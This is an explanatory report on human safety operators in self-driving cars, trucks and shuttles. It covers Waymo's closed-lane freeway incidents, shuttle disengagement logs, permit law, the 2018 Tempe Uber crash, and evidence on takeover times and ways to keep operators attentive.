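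The repair lasted about two months. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three of the cars drove into roadworks on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

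Waymo narrowed its operating limits on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three more cars drove through coned-off sections three days later. A similar measure had failed to keep a car out of the Atlanta flood. Narrower limits protect a car only from hazards the operator knows about, and an operator can know that a closure is planned without knowing exactly when the cones will go out.

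California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the new incidents came despite corrective action and an earlier restriction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will stay until Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. On the same day, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets, by then including Austin, but continued testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

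The recall that followed covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. At the end of November Waymo was still working on the remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Eleven entries in six weeks may be few for the distance driven, but nobody outside the company can calculate a rate without the number of freeway miles. It was partly luck that no road workers were hurt, because a car moving at speed inside the cones has already passed the barrier meant to protect the crew.

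For now, then, Waymo has stewards back behind the wheel on fast roads, though not on city streets.

### Trucks without drivers

Driverless freight has expanded from a small base. Aurora's trucks run on Texas interstates with nobody behind the wheel, and they are harder to stop in an emergency than a car. US rules require most new truck tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet when loaded, which means braking at about 4.7 m/s². With the half-second delay, a truck that just meets this standard needs 104 m to stop from 65 mph on a dry road, compared with 75 m for the car in the table. A fully loaded truck also weighs about 18 times as much as a two-tonne car, so it has about 18 times the kinetic energy at the same speed.

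Aurora began driverless runs in the spring of 2025, and within weeks it moved an observer from the back of the cab to the driver's seat. Paccar, which built the trucks, had asked for this because they contained prototype parts. The observer was not there to drive, and Aurora maintained that its system did not need one. The company has since started running trucks with nobody in that seat.

Aurora's fixed corridors give it an advantage over a robotaxi service that covers a whole region. Its staff can learn every ramp, shoulder and planned closure on a few hundred miles of road. But its fleet of about 30 trucks has had far fewer chances to encounter badly placed cones than Waymo's thousands of cars, so fewer reported problems are only weak evidence that the trucks handle roadworks better.

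### Are motorways the easier roads?

Many engineers expected driving to be automated first on motorways, which have no crossings, few pedestrians or cyclists, and usually a barrier between opposing traffic. Waymo shelved its truck programme in 2023 to concentrate on robotaxis. Next INpact's *Waymo met en pause son développement de camions autonomes* noted then that haulage was supposed to be the less complex problem because trucks drive mostly on motorways. Progress had been slower than expected, though Waymo said it chose robotaxis because they offered the better commercial opportunity.

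Scotland's CAVForth project supports this view because its automated system could manage the fast part of the route. From May 2023, its full-size buses ran between Ferrytoll Park and Ride in Fife and Edinburgh Park at up to 50 mph. According to The Courier, the system drove across the Forth Road Bridge and on the main roads beyond, while a person took over around Ferrytoll and at the Edinburgh Park interchange. Each bus carried a safety driver at the wheel and a "captain" in the passenger area, both trained to take over.

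The trial could not test whether the bus was safe without a driver, because one was always in the seat to step in if the system failed to stop. At 50 mph, a firm stop takes 94 m. For a while the operator, Stagecoach, had people drive the whole route because of what it called development work. It withdrew the service in February 2025 because too few passengers used it. The withdrawal suggests a weak business case, since each bus needed two members of staff, but it is not evidence that the automation was unsafe at speed.

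Human driving gives good support to the argument for motorways, which are among the safest roads per mile. Fewer dangerous surprises could explain this, even though a crash at 65 mph involves nearly seven times the energy of one at 25 mph. If a mile of motorway brings only a tenth as many surprises as a mile of city street, and harm rises in proportion to energy, the motorway is still safer. Harm probably rises faster than energy, which would make the motorway's advantage smaller than in this rough calculation.

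Automated vehicles benefit less from this than people do. Long stretches of steady driving are easy for them, but lanes, cones and signs can change quickly at roadworks, as Knutsson points out in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. A vehicle that does not understand such a scene can stop and ask for help on a city street, but on a motorway it has to get most of the decision right while still moving. Human drivers also have a good record on motorways, so a driverless vehicle that only matches the average driver on city streets may still be worse than the average driver on a motorway.

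## What does a person on board do, and when does the law require one?

A safety operator on a slow shuttle spends much of the day on small jobs that the vehicle cannot do by itself. In Cary's Bond Park in 2023, the attendant did them with a touchscreen and an industrial controller, because the Navya shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. Between them, the trials at Cary and at Koppl in Austria show what a shift involved:

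- Start-up checks. At Koppl, an operator drove the shuttle manually from its garage to the first stop, started the systems and made one run without passengers before anyone boarded.
- Confirming that a turn is safe. The Cary shuttle halted at every stop sign and before left turns that had no green arrow. The attendant looked to see whether the road was clear, then pressed a button to let it go.
- Driving around obstacles. Neither shuttle could pass a parked vehicle, so the operator steered around it manually and switched the automation back on.
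- Restoring a lost signal. If the satellite or data link failed, the attendant drove until it returned.
- Helping passengers. The attendant assisted people with wheelchairs or walkers, lowered the floor for those who found the step difficult, and answered questions.
- Suspending the service. In heavy rain, fog or hail, in sustained wind above 25 mph, or when the battery ran low, the attendant notified a manager, and park staff put up signs at the stops.
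- Logging faults. Koppl's operators filled in a ten-question form after each drive. Beep, which ran the Cary shuttle, had to send federal regulators a monthly list of unplanned disengagements, with the place, weather and speed for each.

The Koppl operators needed an ordinary car licence and a two-day course. Besides the left turns, they had to trigger each departure from a bus stop and each entry onto the priority road. Navya described the shuttle as Level 5, but the trial team rated it Level 3 at best on public roads and Level 2 in some situations.

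Parked cars were one reason, but a more serious one was that the shuttle's lidar did not reliably detect distant vehicles approaching at more than 30 km/h, on a road where they reached 60 km/h. If a shuttle needs six seconds to clear a junction, a car at 60 km/h covers 100 m in that time, so the shuttle must detect any car within at least that distance. It could not warn the operator about a car it had not detected, so the operator had to watch the road throughout, as a driver does at Level 2.

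SAE International's levels are based on design rather than performance, but the team's rating is more useful for deciding whether to put a person on board.

### What the disengagement logs contain

The North Carolina Department of Transportation counted 179 disengagements in Cary, or 2.9 per day of service. The categories that Golchin and colleagues list for the longer trial at UNC Charlotte add up to 267.

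| Cause | Cary | UNC Charlotte | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with traffic lights | 28% | 44.6% | Drove through, or until the link to the lights returned |
| Signal loss | 20% | 7.9% | Drove until the signal returned |
| Blocked stop | 15% | 6.7% | Drove in or out of the stop |
| Other road users | 13% | 18.4% | Drove around the vehicle |
| Fault or error code | 12% | 3.4% | At Charlotte, drove to the next safe stop |
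| Everything else, including vegetation | 12% | 19.1% | Varied |

The largest category of takeovers arose at traffic lights and had little to do with judging traffic. The Cary shuttle relied on a radio signal from a roadside unit, not its cameras, to know when the lights would change. When the link failed, the shuttle could not tell red from green. The department and the town had put up a temporary set of lights to test this link, so the leading cause of takeovers was part of an experiment. Charlotte had four permanent sets, and the operator there drove through them manually to avoid stopping at a green light. Almost half of the takeovers at Charlotte therefore made up for the shuttle's inability to read traffic lights, which a human driver can read at a glance.

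Newer vehicles probably do much of this work themselves. On the Cambridge bus in 2026, BusAndTrainUser saw the system wait for a green filter arrow and set off as soon as it lit up.

The two columns are not fully comparable. At Charlotte, the researchers counted a signal-loss disengagement only if it happened at a junction, so 7.9% probably understates the problem.

It is also hard to tell from these logs how often an operator prevented a crash. "Other road users" mostly means a nearby vehicle that the shuttle treated as an obstacle. Only one Charlotte category specifically covers taking over to protect a child or an elderly or disabled person, and it has a single entry. At Cary, Beep had to notify the regulator separately if the operator acted to avoid an imminent crash. Those notices would be much better evidence of how much the operator contributes to safety than the total number of takeovers.

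### How 98.3% automation can include three takeovers a day

The Cary shuttle was in automated mode for 98.3% of its time on the route. That sounds close to driverless, but the figure depends on how long the takeovers last as well as how many there are:

manual share = number of takeovers × average length / operating time

The shuttle operated for 331 hours. The attendant took over 179 times, for a total of 5.6 hours (1.7% of operating time), or just under two minutes per takeover. There was more than one takeover for every three trips, but the attendant went almost two hours between takeovers on average, long enough for attention to lapse.

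The percentage also leaves out decisions the attendant made while the automation was on. Pressing the button at a stop sign did not put the shuttle into manual mode, so a shuttle could reach 100% automated time and still depend on a person at every junction. If each of the 494 trips included just two such stops, the attendant made nearly 1,000 of these decisions, more than five times the number of disengagements.

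A service can become more reliable while relying more on manual driving. The Charlotte shuttle ran for 76% of its scheduled hours in August and 96% in December, but the typical share of automated time fell from around 95% in July to around 85% in December. Operators may have learned to take over sooner to keep to the timetable, though Golchin and colleagues do not test this.

Takeovers were also frequent in a more recent trial in Turin. An eight-seat electric minibus covered 1,280 km there between October 2025 and March 2026, and its safety operator took control 640 times, or once every 2 km on average, according to Moise (2026), in *Italia testează transportul public al viitorului*. The minibus also braked sharply 471 times. If each Cary trip covered the 1.6-mile route once, the Cary shuttle drove almost exactly the same distance with fewer than a third as many takeovers, but it ran in a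 park with a 15 mph speed limit, while the minibus drove in city traffic. Moise points out that the Turin total does not separate system errors from precautions and ordinary traffic situations.

### What a bus driver does when the bus drives

In Cambridge, the safety operators are professional bus drivers. Four of them, with special training, share the automated route alongside their ordinary bus work. The driver keeps their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over at any moment. Touching the wheel, brake or accelerator immediately ends automated driving.

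Control does not work this way on every bus. In the Gothenburg crash that The Machine Record describes, the safety driver's light press on the brake apparently did not switch off the automation. An operator who switches to another type of bus therefore has to learn how each pedal affects the automation.

The Cambridge driver also acts as the technician. During BusAndTrainUser's visit in February, the automation did not work on the first trip. At the end of the line, the driver restarted the whole system and moved the bus to where it could get an internet connection, and the automation then worked. She also drives the most complicated part of the route, through a hospital and research campus, because that stretch is not yet automated.

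### Looking after passengers

Having an operator on board does not prevent every injury. On 20 February 2020, a shuttle in the Linden district of Columbus was travelling at 7.1 mph when it stopped suddenly, though there was no obstacle. One of its two passengers slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention, according to Smart Columbus' *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024). The steering had deviated slightly from what the shuttle's safety rules allowed, and the shuttle was programmed to stop whenever that happened.

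The low speed gave her little protection, because a passenger slides when the braking is too strong for the friction of the seat. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a plausible figure for a smooth seat, an unbelted passenger starts to slide at

0.3 × 9.8 = 2.9 m/s²

That is no harder than firm braking in an ordinary car. At this rate, a vehicle travelling at 7.1 mph stops in 1.1 seconds, which leaves an operator no time to warn anyone, especially when there is no visible hazard.

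Five days after the fall, NHTSA suspended EasyMile's shuttles across the United States. Before carrying passengers again, the shuttles needed seat belts, more signs and an audio warning about sudden stops. Operators needed extra training and a backup manual remote control, and the company had to measure their performance. EasyMile also adjusted the safety rules so that fewer small deviations would trigger a stop. The belts and the adjusted rules probably did more to prevent another fall than the training could, because both work within that first second.

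An operator can do more after an incident. A review panel in Columbus recommended that operators generally leave the shuttle where it was unless a supervisor or the police told them to move it, and then move it only in manual mode. This advice also guards against the kind of harm the Cruise car caused three years later, when it pulled over with a woman underneath. Operators also had to tell passengers what was happening, and the shuttles were to carry warning triangles. The Linden passengers did not benefit from these changes because the pandemic kept the passenger service from restarting.

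At Cary, the attendant partly made up for missing equipment. People with disabilities who tried the shuttle asked for an automatic ramp, spoken stop announcements and dedicated help from the attendant. Beep could not provide the ramp or the announcements. The automatic ramp available for the French-built vehicle did not meet American accessibility rules. In the general rider survey, 97% reported a good experience with the attendant and 92% with the shuttle, and some riders said the shuttle was safe because the attendant was there.

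Depending on one person also makes a service easy to disrupt. On 21 March 2023 the Cary attendant was ill, nobody local could step in, and the shuttle stayed in its garage all day. Beep then set up a pool of five substitutes, who might have to fly in. The battery was a much more common problem, cutting service short 24 times.

### Why Europe's early shuttles carried stewards

*Automated buses in Europe* (Hagenzieker, Boersma and colleagues, 2021) lists 118 pilots in 18 countries, with data up to January 2020. A steward was mandatory in all of them except the ParkShuttle in Rotterdam, which ran on its own closed track and used magnets in the road to find its position. Two private trials, in Oslo and Salzburg, also ran without a steward. The Salzburg trial carried 16 volunteers on a single day, supervised only from a control room.

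The inventory attributes the use of stewards to national laws, the limits of the technology, and passengers who wanted somebody there. It attributes low speeds and small passenger numbers mainly to the law, which seems to overstate the law's effect, at least for the shuttles of the time. The same researchers describe them as immature vehicles that stopped for any object within a certain distance, and at Koppl the shuttle could not have passed a parked car even if the law had been different.

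They were right to worry about the cost. In more than 70% of the pilots with known capacity, vehicles held no more than 12 passengers, and the steward usually took one of the places. Cary's service carried 1,718 riders in 331 hours, or about five an hour for one steward's wage. Many city buses pick up more than that at a single busy stop. A service on that scale can hardly save money by automating the driving if it has to keep a person on board.

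### Has driverless bus service begun?

Tamminen (2026), in *Driverless robot bus*, announced for the city of Tampere, Finland, that line 301, a feeder to the tram, would run without safety drivers from 24 June 2026. Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) reported that day that the service had started. The buses had run with a safety driver on board since November 2025. They carry up to 12 people at no more than 25 km/h, seat belts are compulsory, and staff at a remote centre monitor them through a continuous audio and video link.

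Kaleva reports that the buses have room for a pram but no ramp or wheelchair space. Removing the driver took away the one person on board who might have helped, although without a ramp a driver could have done little for somebody in a heavy wheelchair.

Norway is using a larger vehicle, but it is less clear whether its driverless service has begun. Since 2022 an 8.3-metre Karsan bus with room for 52 people has carried passengers in Stavanger, on a route that now includes traffic lights and an 800-metre tunnel. The road authority approved driving without a safety driver in April 2026, but only on selected sections, according to Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed*. Futurism reported that the driverless service would start in May if the bus passed a conditional pilot. In late July, Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) reported that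 the first runs without a safety driver were still expected later that month. The start had slipped by about two months, and there is no firm confirmation that it went ahead.

Tu.no called Stavanger the first in Europe, but Tampere's smaller buses had already been running without drivers for four weeks.

The accounts also differ on whether the Norwegian bus will be unstaffed. IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026) reports that the permit no longer requires an attendant, while Tu.no describes an employee who stays on board to help passengers but does not drive. Both can be true if the companies keep an employee on board by choice.

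Two staff shuttles at Zurich Airport began running without safety drivers in September 2026. They carried no passengers for about the first four weeks. The airport retrained the drivers to monitor the shuttles remotely, according to cash.ch's *Flughafen Zürich lässt Shuttlebusse ohne Sicherheitsperson fahren*, so the steward's job moved to a control room, at least initially.

Vy operated the buses in Gothenburg and Stavanger, which were the same model and used an automated driving system from the same supplier. Sweden withdrew its permit after the tram crash, while Norway kept its approval for driving without a safety driver. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given that Stavanger had four years of experience on its own streets and Gothenburg had only about two months. An approval covers a vehicle on a particular route and is little guide to how the same vehicle would perform elsewhere.

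### What the law requires

Few places now have a simple rule that somebody must be on board. More often, the answer depends on a permit.

| Place | Must somebody be on board? | Who answers for the driving if nobody is? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Not always: a trial needs a safety operator, who may be outside the vehicle, and a permit can allow unstaffed passenger services | Under the 2024 act, mainly the company behind the automated driving |
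| European Union | Depends on the country and often on the route | Depends on national law |
| Norway | Depends on the conditions of each permit | Mainly the permit holder |
| US federal rules | No general requirement, but an exemption for an unusual vehicle may impose one | Mostly a matter for the states |
| California | Depends on the type of state permit | The company that holds the permit |
| Texas | No, but commercial services need state authorization | For traffic law, the owner of the automated driving system |

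The British government expects to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, trials follow ordinary road law and an official code of practice. BusAndTrainUser understood current law to require a driver or "safety pilot" to be present, but the code also accepts a safety operator outside the vehicle who can take control. As an interim step, the government planned to offer permits from spring 2026 for taxi-like and bus-like services with no staff on board. Taxi-like services also need consent from the local licensing authority. The Cambridge buses are Level 3 and rely on their drivers, so a permit alone would not be enough for them to run without staff. The local partnership has applied for money to upgrade one to Level 4.

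The EU has common technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, but national authorities decide where they may drive. Germany, for example, approves each operating area and requires a technical supervisor, who can work remotely. Norway has changed its permit conditions without replacing its 2017 testing law. ITS International's *Kolumbus to operate autonomous bus service in Norway* (2018) reported that an earlier licence required an employee of Kolumbus, the public transport authority, to be on board a small shuttle and ready to intervene. The 2026 approval no longer required a safety driver.

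American federal rules mostly concern how a vehicle is built. A car that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can meet the safety standards even if no one sits behind the wheel. The Cary shuttle had none of these, so Beep needed an exemption. NHTSA granted it on condition that a trained safety operator was always on board and able to take control or stop the vehicle. So in 2023 a shuttle limited to 12 mph had to carry a steward in a park, while Waymo was already running empty cars through Phoenix at city speeds. The disengagements show that the shuttle did need its attendant, but the law required one only because the shuttle lacked standard controls and mirrors and so needed an exemption.

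California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company needs further permission to carry paying passengers. Texas also allows automated vehicles to operate without a person on board, and companies seeking authorization there are asked to confirm that their vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. These differences probably help explain why Tesla's robotaxis have safety drivers in California but not in Texas.

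### Who answers for an empty vehicle?

The law usually treats a safety operator at the controls as the driver, even while the automation is driving. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although it had more influence over the car's design than the operator did.

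When nobody is on board, responsibility passes to a company. Britain's act divides it between an authorised company, which answers for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems during journeys without a responsible person inside. If the vehicle injures somebody while driving itself, the insurer pays first under a separate act of 2018 and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The injured person therefore does not have to prove what went wrong in the software before receiving compensation.

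In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator for traffic offences, wherever its staff are. The remote assistant in Michigan who gave the wrong answer about an Austin school bus was therefore not the driver under Texas traffic law. Police in California used to have no driver to give an ordinary ticket to, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance.

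A company can accept a notice or pay a claim from anywhere, but someone sitting beside a passenger on the floor of a shuttle can comfort her better than anyone can remotely. In Tampere, a passenger who needs help must now use the emergency call system and wait for whoever the remote centre can send.

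## How well can a person watch a vehicle that mostly drives itself?

The Cary attendant went almost two hours between takeovers on average, but had to be ready to take over at any moment. As automated driving systems improve, people have to step in less often, which makes it harder for them to stay ready.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, often in unusual conditions and with skills that have faded from lack of use. Ironically, she argued, the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on operator training.

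### Two ways to lose attention

People get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), a test-track experiment that recorded drivers' brain activity, suggests a similar decline in cars.

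Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that the operator trusts because it has worked well. People are worse at detecting failures in a machine that seldom fails. Complacency leads people to look elsewhere, whereas the vigilance decrement can affect someone who is trying hard to watch. A rest break probably helps more with the vigilance decrement.

A more reliable vehicle can be safer overall even if its operator misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose a vehicle makes f dangerous errors per hour and its operator misses a share m of them. The rate of uncaught errors is f × m. If f falls from one in 10 hours to one in 100 hours, but m rises from 2% to 20%, the rate stays at 0.002 per hour. If f then falls to one in 1,000 hours, the rate drops to 0.001 or less, because m cannot exceed 100%. The middle stage is therefore the difficult one, because the vehicle is reliable enough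 that its operator pays less attention, but it still needs supervision.

### The Tempe crash

Uber's test cars were at about that stage in 2018. On the evening of 18 March, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was on its second lap of a mapped 11.2-mile loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

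| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would continue along the next lane | Looking down |
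| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognized an emergency and held back the brakes for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it had no record of her movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

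The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, long enough for a car at the speed limit to travel more than 500 m. She had completed the loop 73 times in automated mode since her training, and the NTSB found no sign that fatigue, drugs or inexperience had contributed.

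An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 m from where it hit Herzberg, with a clear view of her under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. That figure looks too strict, because it seems to subtract the braking time from the time to impact, as though a braking car covered as much ground as one at full speed. At 20 m/s, the car needed about 22 m to stop, so a driver had roughly

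(74 − 22) / 20 = 2.6 seconds

to react.

### What Uber left to its operator

Uber had tried to avoid needless hard stops. When the software detected an emergency that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², it held back the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system slowed the car only gently, without trying to reduce the force of the impact. Some shuttles, by contrast, brake even for leaves. Uber's choice could be reasonable only if the operator reliably responded to hazards that the software did not brake for in time.

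Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognized the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, even without the one-second delay. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and quadrupled the limit.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but the British test centre Thatcham Research got broadly similar results on a closed course, using a real car and a moving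 dummy pushing a bicycle.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut its crews from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Before then, one person watched the road while another recorded events on a laptop. Afterwards, a single operator did both jobs, using a tablet. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the footage. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to know that the problem went beyond one person. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

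The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 under an agreement for three years of supervised probation, WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. Nobody could have acted usefully on an alert 0.2 seconds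 before impact, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and someone doing that would have had a few seconds to react.

### An alert attendant without the controls

When a reversing truck hit a Navya shuttle in Las Vegas in November 2017, the shuttle's attendant was alert and had pressed the emergency stop button before the impact. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, the shuttle then stood still for 11 seconds before the truck's front tyre hit it. The attendant and passengers waved, and he struck the window with his palm to get the truck driver's attention.

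He could not sound the horn or reverse, because both required a hand-held controller that was in a closed compartment at one end of the shuttle. He considered switching to manual mode but felt he had very little time. Keolis, the operating company, did not intend manual mode for emergencies, although it had told NHTSA that trained drivers would always be able to take control if necessary.

Nobody was hurt in the collision. The NTSB attributed it mainly to the truck driver but listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing cause. Keolis then told its attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout.

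The operator in Tempe had a steering wheel and a brake but was not watching the road. The attendant in Las Vegas was watching, but his only control was a stop button. The vehicle had already stopped, so the button was little use, and training him to pay closer attention would not have helped.

### How long does a takeover take?

Takeover time is the interval between a vehicle's request for a person to drive and that person's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. Of the studies it covers, the most relevant to professional safety operators is a 2019 study by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. The manufacturers' mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall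 mean of 1.14 seconds.

A separate analysis of 520 cases from the literature gave a mean of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Many of the participants were ordinary drivers in simulators, often busy with something else, while test drivers usually keep their hands close to the wheel. That probably explains much of the gap. The manufacturers also measured their own drivers, perhaps not all in the same way.

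The table converts these times into the distance that a vehicle covers before the person does anything.

| Takeover time | At 12 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s, mean from manufacturers' reports | 6 m | 33 m |
| 2.72 s, mean from the wider literature | 15 m | 79 m |
| 19.79 s, slowest study mean | 106 m | 575 m |

The vehicle then still has to brake, which adds a long distance on a fast road. Liang and colleagues note that most takeovers are fairly quick but a few take far longer, so a system designed around the average gives some drivers too little time. In one experiment they cite, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic, where a mistake is more likely to involve another vehicle.

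Drivers given very little time to take over tend to react quickly but steer or brake too hard. More time helps up to a point, but drivers may treat a request that comes too early as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the system predict how long the particular driver will need and add a margin.

These takeover times are measured from the vehicle's request, so they leave out the time an operator needs to notice an error the vehicle has not detected. In Tempe, the request came far too late for an operator to take over, even at the fastest of these average times. The manufacturers' mean of 1.14 seconds therefore measures how quickly operators respond to an alarm, and is weak evidence of how well they respond without one.

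### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Uber changed several things at once before it resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so no one could tell from its later record which change made the difference. The evidence for each remedy has to come from elsewhere, and it is stronger for some than for others.

**Monitoring cameras.** Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. By a rough estimate from the Tempe timeline, a chime three seconds into the operator's last glance would have sounded when the car was about 57 m from Herzberg. The car needed 22 m to stop, so the operator would have had about 1.7 seconds to react. That is longer than the manufacturers' mean reaction time but shorter than the mean in the wider literature, so the chime might or might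 not have prevented the crash. It would very probably have exposed the operator's phone use earlier, since seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds. But the camera only tracks gaze, so it would miss an operator who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

**Two-person crews.** Uber went back to putting two people in each car, and the NTSB regards the second as both another pair of eyes and a reminder to the first of their duties. If each person independently missed 20% of dangerous errors, only 4% would get past both. But their misses are unlikely to be independent, because the same uneventful hours make both less attentive. The true figure is probably between 4% and 20%, though the NTSB does not measure it. A second wage is also a heavy cost for any service that carries passengers.

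After the Tempe crash, Uber cut the maximum time an operator could drive from ten hours to four per shift, and the maximum time without a break from 4.5 hours to two. Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but the Tempe operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes when the crash happened. If attention begins to fall within half an hour, as in Mackworth's experiments, even two hours without a break is long.

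*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) reports a virtual-reality study with 104 participants and 304 takeovers. People with experience of taking control were less likely to respond dangerously slowly, and doing another task during automated driving slowed responses to the vehicle's requests to take over. Practice therefore seems to help people respond once they know they must, but it is less clear that it keeps them watching. Uber's three-week course included a closed track with motorized dummies that stepped into the road, and the Tempe operator had completed her training no more than nine months before the crash.

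Staging surprise faults during ordinary shifts might work better, because operators would face faults more often. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Unlike a false image, however, a staged steering error in traffic could hurt someone. A company could stage faults safely on a closed track or in a simulator, but operators there would know that a test was likely.

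**Keeping the controls within reach** is the easiest remedy, and the Las Vegas collision directly supports it. In the 11 seconds available, an attendant holding the controller could at least have sounded the horn, and might have backed the vehicle away if the road behind was clear. This remedy doesn't help if the operator has stopped watching.

The best-tested remedy is emergency braking that works separately from the automated driving system, and the Thatcham tests used a real car. It protects people even if the operator is looking at a phone. After the crash, Uber solved the radar conflict and left Volvo's system switched on, which suggests that the technical problem was always solvable.

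### What a good test record can prove

There is also good evidence that people can supervise automated vehicles. Companies have tested these vehicles over many millions of miles with trained operators on board, and serious crashes have been few. The frequent takeovers on the Turin minibus show that people can intervene routinely. Supervision clearly works well enough for frequent, visible problems such as a parked van or a lost signal.

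Uber had a fairly good record before the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a pedestrian vandalized it. In the other two, the test car hit a bent bollard and a parked car, the latter after its operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. Uber's fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Before the crash, anyone judging by these results could have concluded that one operator per car was enough.

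Most of those trips never tested the operator. When the car makes no dangerous error, an operator who watches television gets the same result as one who watches the road. Only trips with such an error show how well the operator was watching, and there may be very few of them. Suppose there were ten and the operators caught every error. If their true chance of missing an error were 26%, they would still catch all ten about one time in 20, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect record on ten dangerous errors is therefore compatible with operators missing as many as a quarter of such errors in the long run, however many trips had none.

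Operators also get most of their practice on common faults. Someone who has steered past 200 parked vans has learned to expect the car to stop and wait for help, which prepares them poorly for a car that continues at full speed towards a person.

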